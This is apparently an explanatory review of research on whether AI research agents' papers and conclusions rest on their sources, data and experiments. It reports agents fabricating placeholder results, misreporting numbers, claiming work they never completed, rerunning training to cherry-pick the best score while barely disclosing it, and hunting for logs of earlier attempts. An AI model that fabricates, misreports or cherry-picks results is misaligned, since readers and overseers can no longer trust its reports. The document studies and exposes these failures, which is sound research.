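Here g is a gradient, and H describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. An example gets a high score if learning from it would shift the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more probable. For a large model, H is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers use approximations.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested these estimates in *Under the Influence* (2026) by retraining small models. They trained one on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that connected certain pairs of names, such as Warsaw and Poland. Accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some of the sentences may have escaped the filter, and the second model may have guessed well from general patterns. Either way, a model can often give a fact without having seen any obvious statement of it.

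They then examined the 261 facts that only the first model had learned. With one method, 19% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned only one. The scores worked somewhat better for grammar. In some cases, the models may have learned from indirect evidence, so a sentence that doesn't state the fact isn't necessarily a mistake. But a reader could not use the highest-scoring sentences as references.

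Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar difference in a model with eight billion parameters. Keyword search was better at finding training passages that stated a fact, while their influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer. They confirmed this by training the model briefly on each passage. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models, so results from the smallest models may overstate the difference.

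Influence scores can also measure influence inaccurately. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found that the scores only weakly predict the effect of removing training examples or changing their weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies redundancy as one cause of poor performance. This resembles the problem with A and E above, but training data may contain thousands of copies of a fact.

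A simpler method is to look for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with the full training text of OLMo, a family of open models. The text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the most unusual ones, and displays up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool uses a prebuilt index, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. For example, a user can select a sentence about the Space Needle in Seattle and open a web page that contains the same words.

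A match proves that those words were in the training text, but the model may have learned the fact from another document that words it differently. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The lack of a match proves little, because a model can paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a longer piece of code stopped OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first. The method also requires the complete training text, which many developers keep secret.

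### From short questions to scientific reports

Most of these experiments used models with three to eight billion parameters and asked for a single name or fact. Such questions make post-rationalisation easy, because the model has often seen the answer in training. If a research agent cites a paper published after its model was trained, the model can't have learned that paper's results in training, but the agent could still post-rationalise its background statements and its interpretation of the results. Larger models remember more but may also follow their sources more closely, so it's hard to predict whether they post-rationalise more or less often.

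An agent can also rely on a document that doesn't support any sentence in its report. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, studied an agent that searched Wikipedia up to four times per question. For one question, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It then searched for her name and found the party. The first passage would fail a check for support, even though the agent needed it to find the answer.

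To measure how common this is, they deleted each document that the agent had read and ran the rest of the search again. They counted a document as useful if deleting it worsened the overall result, based on the final answer, the results of the next search and the number of steps. They also tested whether each document helped a model answer the question when the model read it alone. Across 23,322 cases, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.026), and 35.7% of documents helped the agent but did not help a model that read them alone. With a different measure of relevance, the figure was 27.2%. ContextCite could miss documents like these if applied only to the final step, when the agent writes its answer.

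A similar problem arises when several agents work together, because the agent that writes the report may see only summaries of papers, as in the systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined. Removing a summary would show whether that agent relied on it, but not whether the summary was based on the paper. Testing that requires changing the paper before the first agent reads it.

Such tests can take a long time. A Kosmos run can involve about 1,500 papers and last up to 12 hours, so repeating it without each paper in turn could take 18,000 hours, or about two years, if the runs were consecutive. Many of the papers would also repeat one another's findings, so removing them one at a time could miss their effect. Testing the papers an agent read cannot show the effect of those it never opened. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) notes that what an agent finds early affects its later searches and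 when it stops, so the papers it reads may be unrepresentative.

Testing only a report's most important claims is more practical. A laboratory could run the agent ten times with the original genetic study and ten times with an altered copy, then compare the results. If the agent writes that protein Q raises the risk in nine runs with the original but only two with the altered copy, it very probably relied on the study. If it writes this in nine runs with each version, the laboratory should look for other papers that state the finding, remove them, and test the claim again.

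## Do AI-written papers match the work that was done?

An agent that runs experiments can cite every source correctly in its paper and still describe an experiment it never ran, or report a number from the wrong experiment. Google's audit of ScientistOne and competing systems found both faults, and the study of claim drift counted similar mismatches, but those tests covered only a few computing projects. In 2026, researchers gave agents problems from several sciences, and other researchers then traced individual numbers in the resulting papers back to the agents' files.

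### Older checks

Readers of a human-written paper usually can't see the files behind it, so older checks look for contradictions within the paper. The GRIM test catches averages that are impossible for the number of people studied. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 must be wrong. The program statcheck recalculates p-values from other figures that psychology papers usually print. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. *Beyond fabrication* recounts a study that used statcheck to recalculate roughly a quarter of a million p-values. Around half of the papers contained one or more that did not match the other figures. Neither method would catch the misattributed hazard ratio in the protein Q report, because 1.40 is a possible value.

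An agent leaves behind code, logs and result files that a checker can compare with the paper. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, did this for Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of ten machine learning tasks, the agent's results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Typically the code had crashed or a required package was missing, and the agent generated plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when instructed not to fabricate anything.

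Human reviewers noticed some of these cases because the numbers made no sense. In one paper, random sampling scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. LLM judges that could read the code and logs found more cases. The benchmark contains 201 tasks, but Chen and colleagues ran the experimental stage on only ten, so the often-quoted 80% figure comes from ten runs of a model from early 2025.

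### Fifteen problems set by scientists

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed follow-ups to their own papers that would deserve publication if done well and that nobody had yet published. This produced 15 problems that an agent could work on entirely by computer, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Some require a better method, while others are more open, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum calculation can tolerate before its output fails.

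Nobody knows the answers to these problems, so there is nothing to grade a paper against. Instead, each scientist stated in advance what a successful paper would have to do. A language model turned these statements into detailed task descriptions and lists of questions for a judge, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The questions test three conditions:

- **Integrity.** The paper describes only work that the agent did, and its numbers match the records.
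- **Completeness.** The agent has handed in everything the task requires, including code and logs.
- **Sufficiency.** The work reaches the standard the scientist set.

The agents' task description included all of this. The agents also received the original paper with its code and data, and they had internet access, substantial computing power and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the researchers restarted it up to five times.

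GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times, and a paper passed a question if at least three of the four verdicts were favourable. To meet a condition, it had to pass every question under that condition. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers:

| Agent | Papers that met the integrity condition | Integrity questions passed | Other questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |
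| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 15 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 15 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 of 15 | 54% | 44% |

None of the 135 papers met all three conditions of integrity, completeness and sufficiency. All of them failed on sufficiency, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and it also passed on integrity.

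*Beyond fabrication* uses a strict rule in which one failed integrity question fails the whole paper. The judge's final verdicts covered 2,376 of these questions, or about 18 per paper. Many published human papers would probably fail at least one too, and without a human comparison group it is hard to say how much worse the agents are. But the strict rule doesn't explain most of the failures, because the judge recorded 469 failed questions, an average of about four for each failing paper. If a paper needed to pass only 90% of its integrity questions, 31 papers would pass instead of 21, and six of the nine agents would still have no passing papers.

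Incompleteness is a less worrying failure. In 128 papers, the agent left out required files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the final tests. Such a plan shows whether the agent chose its tests before seeing the results, but a paper can be sound without one. However, 83 papers also missed the scientific targets.

### What went wrong

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven kinds. A paper could have more than one:

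| Failure | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used data reserved for the final test during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the method used for comparison | 15 |
| The agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 |

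The behaviour in the last row is the closest to what Chen and colleagues found in 2025, and it is now rare, at least on these tasks. Most mismatches are subtler. One paper reported 400 epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs show 320. Another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. These descriptions are close to the work that was done, and a reader without the logs would have no reason to doubt them.

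Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see how failures arose. In 58 of them, the agent accepted its own checks too easily. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the first program instead of the original plan, so it reported that 41 of 41 were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on this result in later reviews.

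In 34 runs, the agent recognised a shortfall and went ahead anyway. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method for predicting energies and forces in metals that did worse than the existing method on all three additional metals it tried. It acknowledged this, based the paper on the disappointing results and confirmed that its records were complete. The work fell short of the scientist's standard, but it was not an integrity failure because the reporting was honest. In 21 runs, the agent replaced the task with a smaller or easier one.

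Running an agent for longer might not help. Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on different problems and found that the longer runs did no better than the shorter ones. However, harder problems may take longer, which could hide a benefit from the extra time.

To test the judge, Lee and colleagues gave scientists anonymous papers by three of the agents and compared their criticisms with the judge's verdicts. The verdicts agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether the papers had achieved the goal. The scientists also made 73 criticisms about scientific quality and impact. The judge's list of questions covered about three quarters of these, and the verdicts agreed with 64% of those covered. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which no question on the list addressed.

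This comparison shows that the judge usually finds the faults that scientists find. But because the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, it can't show how often the judge faults something a scientist would accept. It is also weak evidence about the integrity verdicts, because the scientists received the papers to read, while the integrity questions depend on the code and logs.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

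The 85 papers with contradictory numbers could contain invented results or real results in the wrong place. To find out which is more common, one of the researchers behind *Beyond fabrication* labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions:

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the result described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else | 47 |
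| Not found | No entry in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it wrongly | 45 |

The files did not support 53 of the numbers, and 47 of those 53 had the wrong source. Correcting for a sample that included too many numbers that were easy to trace puts that share at 81%. One paper reported a fidelity (how closely a quantum state matches the intended one) of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the score of the older method it was meant to improve on. Another reported a standard deviation, which measures how spread out results are, as an error rate. Others presented the result of a single run as the average of several.

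A second researcher independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 45, though the first had already corrected four labels that broke the written rules. The first researcher also relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels. Fifteen labels stayed the same and the other five changed to "wrong source", so the original labels may understate how many numbers are wrong.

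It is less certain why the numbers are wrong. A number is labeled "wrong source" if the same value occurs anywhere else in the files, and the files contain so many values that coincidences are common. One paper stated that its method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57. The only match was a log line showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds, which is unlikely to be where the agent got the figure. The researchers also altered the last digits of numbers from ten of the submissions to make them wrong, and about 87% of the altered values still occurred somewhere in the files. Therefore, even if the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, most would still have been labeled "wrong source". The fidelity of 0.9992 and similar cases are clearly misattributions, but the figure of four in five doesn't show that invention is rare.

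### An automatic checker

The coincidences also explain why searching the files for a reported number is a poor test. Such a search accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. The researchers behind *Beyond fabrication* therefore wrote a checker that also looks at the words around each number. It uses fixed rules and no language model, and reads only files of results written by programs, because a number in the agent's own prose or code is not evidence that an experiment produced it. For each number in a paper, it takes these steps:

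1. **Match the value.** Find every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. Ignore large dumps of raw data, where almost any value may turn up.
2. **Compare the words.** Score each match by how many words its label and file name share with the sentence or table cell in the paper, and keep the highest score.
3. **Try decoys.** Repeat the first two steps with ten slightly different values, which should not be in the files under the same description.

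The score in the second step is:

**score = S / √(T × C)**

C is the count of distinct words around the number in the paper, S is how many of those words also appear with the entry in the files, and T is the count of distinct words across both places. Common words such as "the" are left out. Dividing by T lowers the score of long, general labels that would overlap with almost anything.

The checker then gives each number one of three verdicts. A number is "certified" if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score. It is "unattributed" if its value is in the files but it fails either test, and "untraced" if its value is not in the files.

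One paper stated that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched this value. The better match, with a score of 0.38, was labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and had the value 0.87487, which rounds to 0.8749. The decoys ran from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out the reported value. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number.

Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one version of a model. The value occurred 24 times in the files, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. The human labels agree with both verdicts.

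The protein Q report shows how the checker can fail. Suppose the words around the hazard ratio are "adjusted", "hazard", "ratio", "protein", "heart" and "failure", and the 1.40 in the files has the label "simple_analysis_hazard_ratio". Two words match, and the two sets contain eight different words in all, so the score is 2 / √(8 × 6), or 0.29. If no decoy scores as high, the checker will certify the number, although it comes from the wrong analysis. The correct value, 1.15, would score 0.46 under the label "adjusted_analysis_hazard_ratio", but the checker scores only entries that match the reported number.

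Such mistakes were uncommon. Of the 85 labelled numbers that the checker certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92%. On papers that the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. Comparing the words accounts for most of the misattributions caught. The decoys guard against numbers that match by coincidence, and adding them cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 19% to 1.3%.

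The checker achieves this by certifying only about 23% of all reported results. Of the 126 labelled numbers it didn't certify, 80 were traceable. Some of these appeared in sentences with several other numbers, so the surrounding words matched no single entry well. Others had vague labels in the files, or were in tables of similar results where the decoys scored just as high. Treating "not certified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right, so it makes sense to approve what the checker certifies and have a person review the rest.

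The researchers also showed Claude Opus 5.5 the three best matches for each number and asked it to apply the same labels as the human annotators. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, while the checker certified only 49%. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with the checker's seven. Because it accepted so many more numbers, 89% of its approvals were still correct, close to the checker's rate. The two work best together, since 51 of the 52 numbers that both approved were traceable, counting only numbers not used to tune the checker.

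When the researchers ran the checker on 99 of the submissions, it certified an average of 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. They attribute the gap to real differences in traceability, because in the labelled sample the checker certified about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents. However, they deliberately drew about 40% of that sample from certified numbers, which pushes those two shares together. Some of the gap may instead reflect which agents label their results clearly.

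Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the official judge, but only 14% of its numbers were certified. The judging included only two or three questions about numbers per paper, so it probably covered the main results and missed problems elsewhere. A researcher read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable, but the agent had calculated others while writing and never saved them.

### How much depends on the judge

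GPT-6 Astra was both the official judge and the model behind the best-scoring agent. Language models sometimes prefer their own writing, so this is an obvious reason for suspicion. To test the verdicts, the researchers behind *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions using the same instructions and questions. This table shows the share of integrity questions that the papers failed:

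| Papers by agents using | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic models | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges and the automatic checker, which has no model to favour, found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models, so GPT-6 Astra's lead probably isn't a result of judging its own papers. The other judge, Opus 5.5, was also a contestant, and its verdicts differed most from the official ones on papers by models from its own developer, Anthropic. That could be favouritism, but with 30 papers the difference could easily be due to chance.

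The number of passes is much less certain than the ranking. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity, twice as many as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. It passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that it had passed. No expert has determined which judge was right in these eight cases. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the models may not be the only reason they disagreed.

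The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same paper. Lee and colleagues had each of the two models grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict every time for 87% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 for 69%. Opus 5.5 also found that one paper met all three conditions in at least one of its four gradings, but not in all of them. The findings that 114 papers failed on integrity and that none met every condition therefore reflect one judge's verdicts, and another judge might fail fewer papers on integrity and find some that meet every condition. It is much less likely that another judge would find most of the papers trustworthy, since even the more lenient of the two failed 18 of 30 in a sample that deliberately included papers the official judge had passed.

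### Reporting only the best run

A paper can mislead even if every number in it is correct and comes from the right experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research group Epoch AI had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each try to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training, Epoch found that it achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

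Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The agents had repeatedly trained nearly identical models and reported the best scores. Training is partly random, so scores vary from run to run even when nothing important changes. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's average score.

The agents' own notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the results, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Both also described their methods at length as if the methods were new and effective, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. Owen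 and Bye don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion.

The automatic checker could certify a score chosen this way, because the score is in the files under the right label. To notice the problem, a reader needs to know how many runs there were and how the agent chose among them. The agent could provide this information by listing every run with its score, including runs it left out of the paper.

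## Do research agents let evidence change their conclusions?

An agent can report every result accurately and still draw a conclusion that those results contradict. To see how often this happens, some researchers have read agents' working records. Others have altered the data and checked whether the conclusions changed.

### What agents do with the results they gather

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating a microscope. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution or the structure of an unknown molecule. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran with two simple scaffolds. A scaffold is the software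 that passes tool results to the model and asks it for the next step.

A trace is the full record of a run, including the agent's written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned a sample of traces into diagrams by labelling steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence or interpretations and drawing links between them. For example, a link might run from a result to the hypothesis it contradicts. The researchers then counted the traces that contained certain patterns:

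| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never used one of its results | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| The agent never tested one of its hypotheses | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| The agent replaced a hypothesis because of contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

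Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports a sample of 619 traces and describes the 53% as claims without any supporting evidence. That description differs slightly from the measure, since an agent may infer a hypothesis from good evidence and never test it.

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, in which the size of each signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produced it. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogens where the real spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, arguing that simulations can contain errors. A simulation may well misplace a signal slightly, but the number of hydrogens follows directly from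 the structure, so this was a poor reason to dismiss the mismatch.

The 68% figure probably makes agents look worse than they are. The labelling rules counted every tool result as evidence, even if the tool had only copied a file. That may be why the rate was higher for procedural tasks (82%) than for tasks that required hypotheses (60%). A trace also counts if it contains even one unused result, which penalises agents that gather more results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls and performed best on the tasks, yet it had the highest rate.

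The labelling model could also miss links. It read about 20 messages at a time and had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of, so evidence that an agent used much later could appear unused. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with about 96% of the labels and links. But they seem to have reviewed only the labels and links the model produced, in which case their agreement doesn't show how many links it missed.

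The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it doesn't measure how often a refutation changed an agent's conclusion. It is more useful to compare revisions with contradictions left unresolved, which occurred in 23% of traces for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore revised a hypothesis in more traces than it left a contradiction unresolved. The text of an appendix gives much lower revision rates, of 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the figures in the table above fit the overall 26%. The study has no human comparison group either, and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that people don't spontaneously question their own results without training.

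Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated whether the model or the scaffold matters more. They measured each model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions, then used these scores and other factors to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation they could explain, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone will not fix the problem. But these percentages are about task success, not how agents treated evidence. They also compared three very different models but only two scaffolds, which were similar, so their results don't establish what a more elaborate scaffold would achieve.

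A further experiment gives clearer evidence that agents get stuck. The researchers had agents continue earlier runs from partway through, using the record of previous steps. On tasks that required identifying ions or molecules, agents that took over near the end of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time.

### Newer models and altered data

Developers have since replaced all three of those models. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested newer ones on 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with a fixed set of possible answers. For each question, they made several versions of the data, including one with the evidence for the correct answer removed and one with the evidence reversed to favour a different answer. A statistical check confirmed that each change had the intended effect.

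One question was which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The correct answer was PECAM1, but the researchers had deleted that gene from the data. The agent noticed it was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left".

Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy as the share of cases in which an agent answers correctly with the original data, changes its answer or reports a problem when the evidence is missing, and gives the new answer when the evidence is reversed.

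| Model | Correct with the data | Correct without the data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The last column is partly a result of the format, which required the agents to choose an answer. When the evidence for one answer is missing, ruling out the others is a sensible way to choose. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents gave the old answer less than half as often.

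Reversed evidence is a fairer test because it supports a definite answer. A scientist might still distrust one dataset that contradicts well-established biology, but most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of different cells.

The agents most likely failed to follow reversed evidence because their existing knowledge outweighed the data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, the share of runs in which the Claude agents followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, so they could clearly analyse the data. If this explanation is right, agents will respond least to new evidence when it overturns something well known.

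Other work confirms that recent models can revise their beliefs well when a task asks them to. The standard for doing so is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new result if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If two hypotheses are equally likely, and a result has a probability of 80% under the first and 20% under the second, the result raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 80%. A second such result would raise it to 94%.

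*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how well models update probabilities on new evidence, using invented proteins and experiments for which the correct probabilities could be calculated. The models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered directly, but came close to the correct probabilities when they could reason at length and run code. However, the models were explicitly asked for a probability after each experiment. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work never updated a stated belief in light of the results.

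### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

Researchers can also invent laws of nature to stop agents from relying on what they already know. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a test by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. The test used five virtual worlds based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had around five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, and three to six fictitious instruments. An agent called Albert had up to 24 hours to explore each world. One role within Albert proposed hypotheses, another chose which to test, and a third ran the experiments.

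The results varied a great deal between worlds. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world, but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics. The correct findings are still real discoveries from experiments, since the models could not have memorised unpublished rules.

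The scoring was generous, though, because Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs and did not penalise false rules. An agent that reported three correct rules and two false ones would score the same as one that reported only the three correct rules. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts, so the researchers isolated each run from the others.

Research agents may find it harder to accept a law that differs only slightly from a familiar one than a completely strange one. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave a Claude agent data from simulated worlds with altered physical laws. In one, drag increased with speed to the power of 1.6, instead of in direct proportion to speed. One agent's analysis favoured a power of about 1.54, but the agent reported the ordinary law because it was simpler, and that law still predicted new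 data well enough to pass the test. But agents recovered an altered law of gravity in four of five runs.

Across 20 runs with altered laws, the agents' answers predicted new data well in eight and matched the true law in five, which shows that an answer can predict well without being the correct law. Chauhan had completed only two comparison runs with ordinary laws, so the study can't show that familiarity caused the failures.

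### Right results with wrong explanations

The same gap appears in a study of a simulated particle detector. In *Position*, a paper accepted for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Eulig (2026) asked agents to distinguish muons from electrons. Each particle produces light as it passes through ice, and the detector records when the photons arrive. Eulig looked for cases in which an agent's result held up under the conditions it had tested, but the agent's explanation contradicted its own data or generalized further than the data supported.

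Three agents independently concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons, when the reverse is true. They had measured the share of photons that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. With the detector 10 metres away, this was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. But within the first nanosecond, 37% of a muon's photons had arrived, compared with 17% of an electron's. Electrons produced about eight times as many photons in these events, so a few were likely to arrive very late. These late photons lengthened the event, so almost all the others fell in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles left only a few photons, the share was 51% for both and the method no longer worked.

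Eulig also gave five agents background information containing a false statement about the timing. All five checked it against their data and rejected it. But one of them then defended its own method by claiming that muon arrival times have a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own results gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres. An agent that tests a claim it is given may therefore not test its own claims in the same way.

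Eulig found this pattern in 4 of 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6. The conference abstract of *Position* reports it in 4 of 8 episodes with two Gemini 2.5 models, but the full paper reports 3 of 8 because the result itself turned out to be wrong in one episode. The study used one simulation, and one person classified the cases, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

In some of these cases, a reviewer can test the agent's explanation simply by deriving a prediction from it about a distance the agent did not use as support, then checking that prediction. This test exposed four of the seven faulty explanations. Exposing the other three required a reviewer who already knew a better measure of timing. Eulig designed both checks after seeing the cases, so they may work less well on new ones.

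### Can written reasoning serve as the justification?

A reader might look for an agent's justification in its chain of thought, the text a model produces on the way to an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2022 finding that models solve simple problems better when asked to think step by step. Since 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to do this automatically. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

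One way to test this is to plant a hint. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but justified it with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern. Another way is to change the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the part that was changed. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task.

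Those results are from models that are several generations old, but later studies raise similar doubts. In a 2025 study of open reasoning models, reported by Quanta Magazine, 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Researchers at Arizona State University found that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when they replaced its correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text. The researchers Quanta interviewed acknowledged that findings on smaller open models may not apply to the latest commercial ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought.

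Zhang and Li's experiment is more recent and closer to scientific work. They gave LLM judges a condensed record of each run and the original correct answer. When the evidence was reversed, the judges usually scored an agent that ignored the change higher than one that followed it. The judges did better when told to assess whether the answer was based on the data. The agents themselves claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the new evidence.

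The record of a single run cannot show whether the answer depended on the data. Zhang and Li point out that two agents could write identical reasoning about the original data and still respond differently if the data changed. Similarly, the record cannot show whether an answer depended on the passages it cites.

An unfaithful chain of thought can still give good grounds for a claim, as a citation added afterwards can. A faithful one can also be wrong, and the agents that misunderstood the photon timing may have described their reasoning accurately. Written reasoning can therefore justify a claim to a reader who checks each step, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will treat the next set of results.

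### Can later checks make up for a poor process?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it" until developers train models to reason better. An agent that ignores contrary evidence may get one problem right, but that gives little reason to trust it on another. Jablonka, one of the study's authors, told Science News that scientists typically can't trust a result unless they trust the process behind it.

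The obvious reply is that someone can check the result afterwards. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that asking what models can do is more productive than asking how they do it. Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification also favours this reply. If a chemist made the proposed isopropyl ester and its spectrum matched that of the unknown molecule, the match would be good evidence for the structure, however badly the agent had reasoned. In this case the spectra would not match, and the check would expose the mistake. This reply is compatible with the position of Ríos-García and colleagues, who rule out only a justification that rests on the agent's own process.

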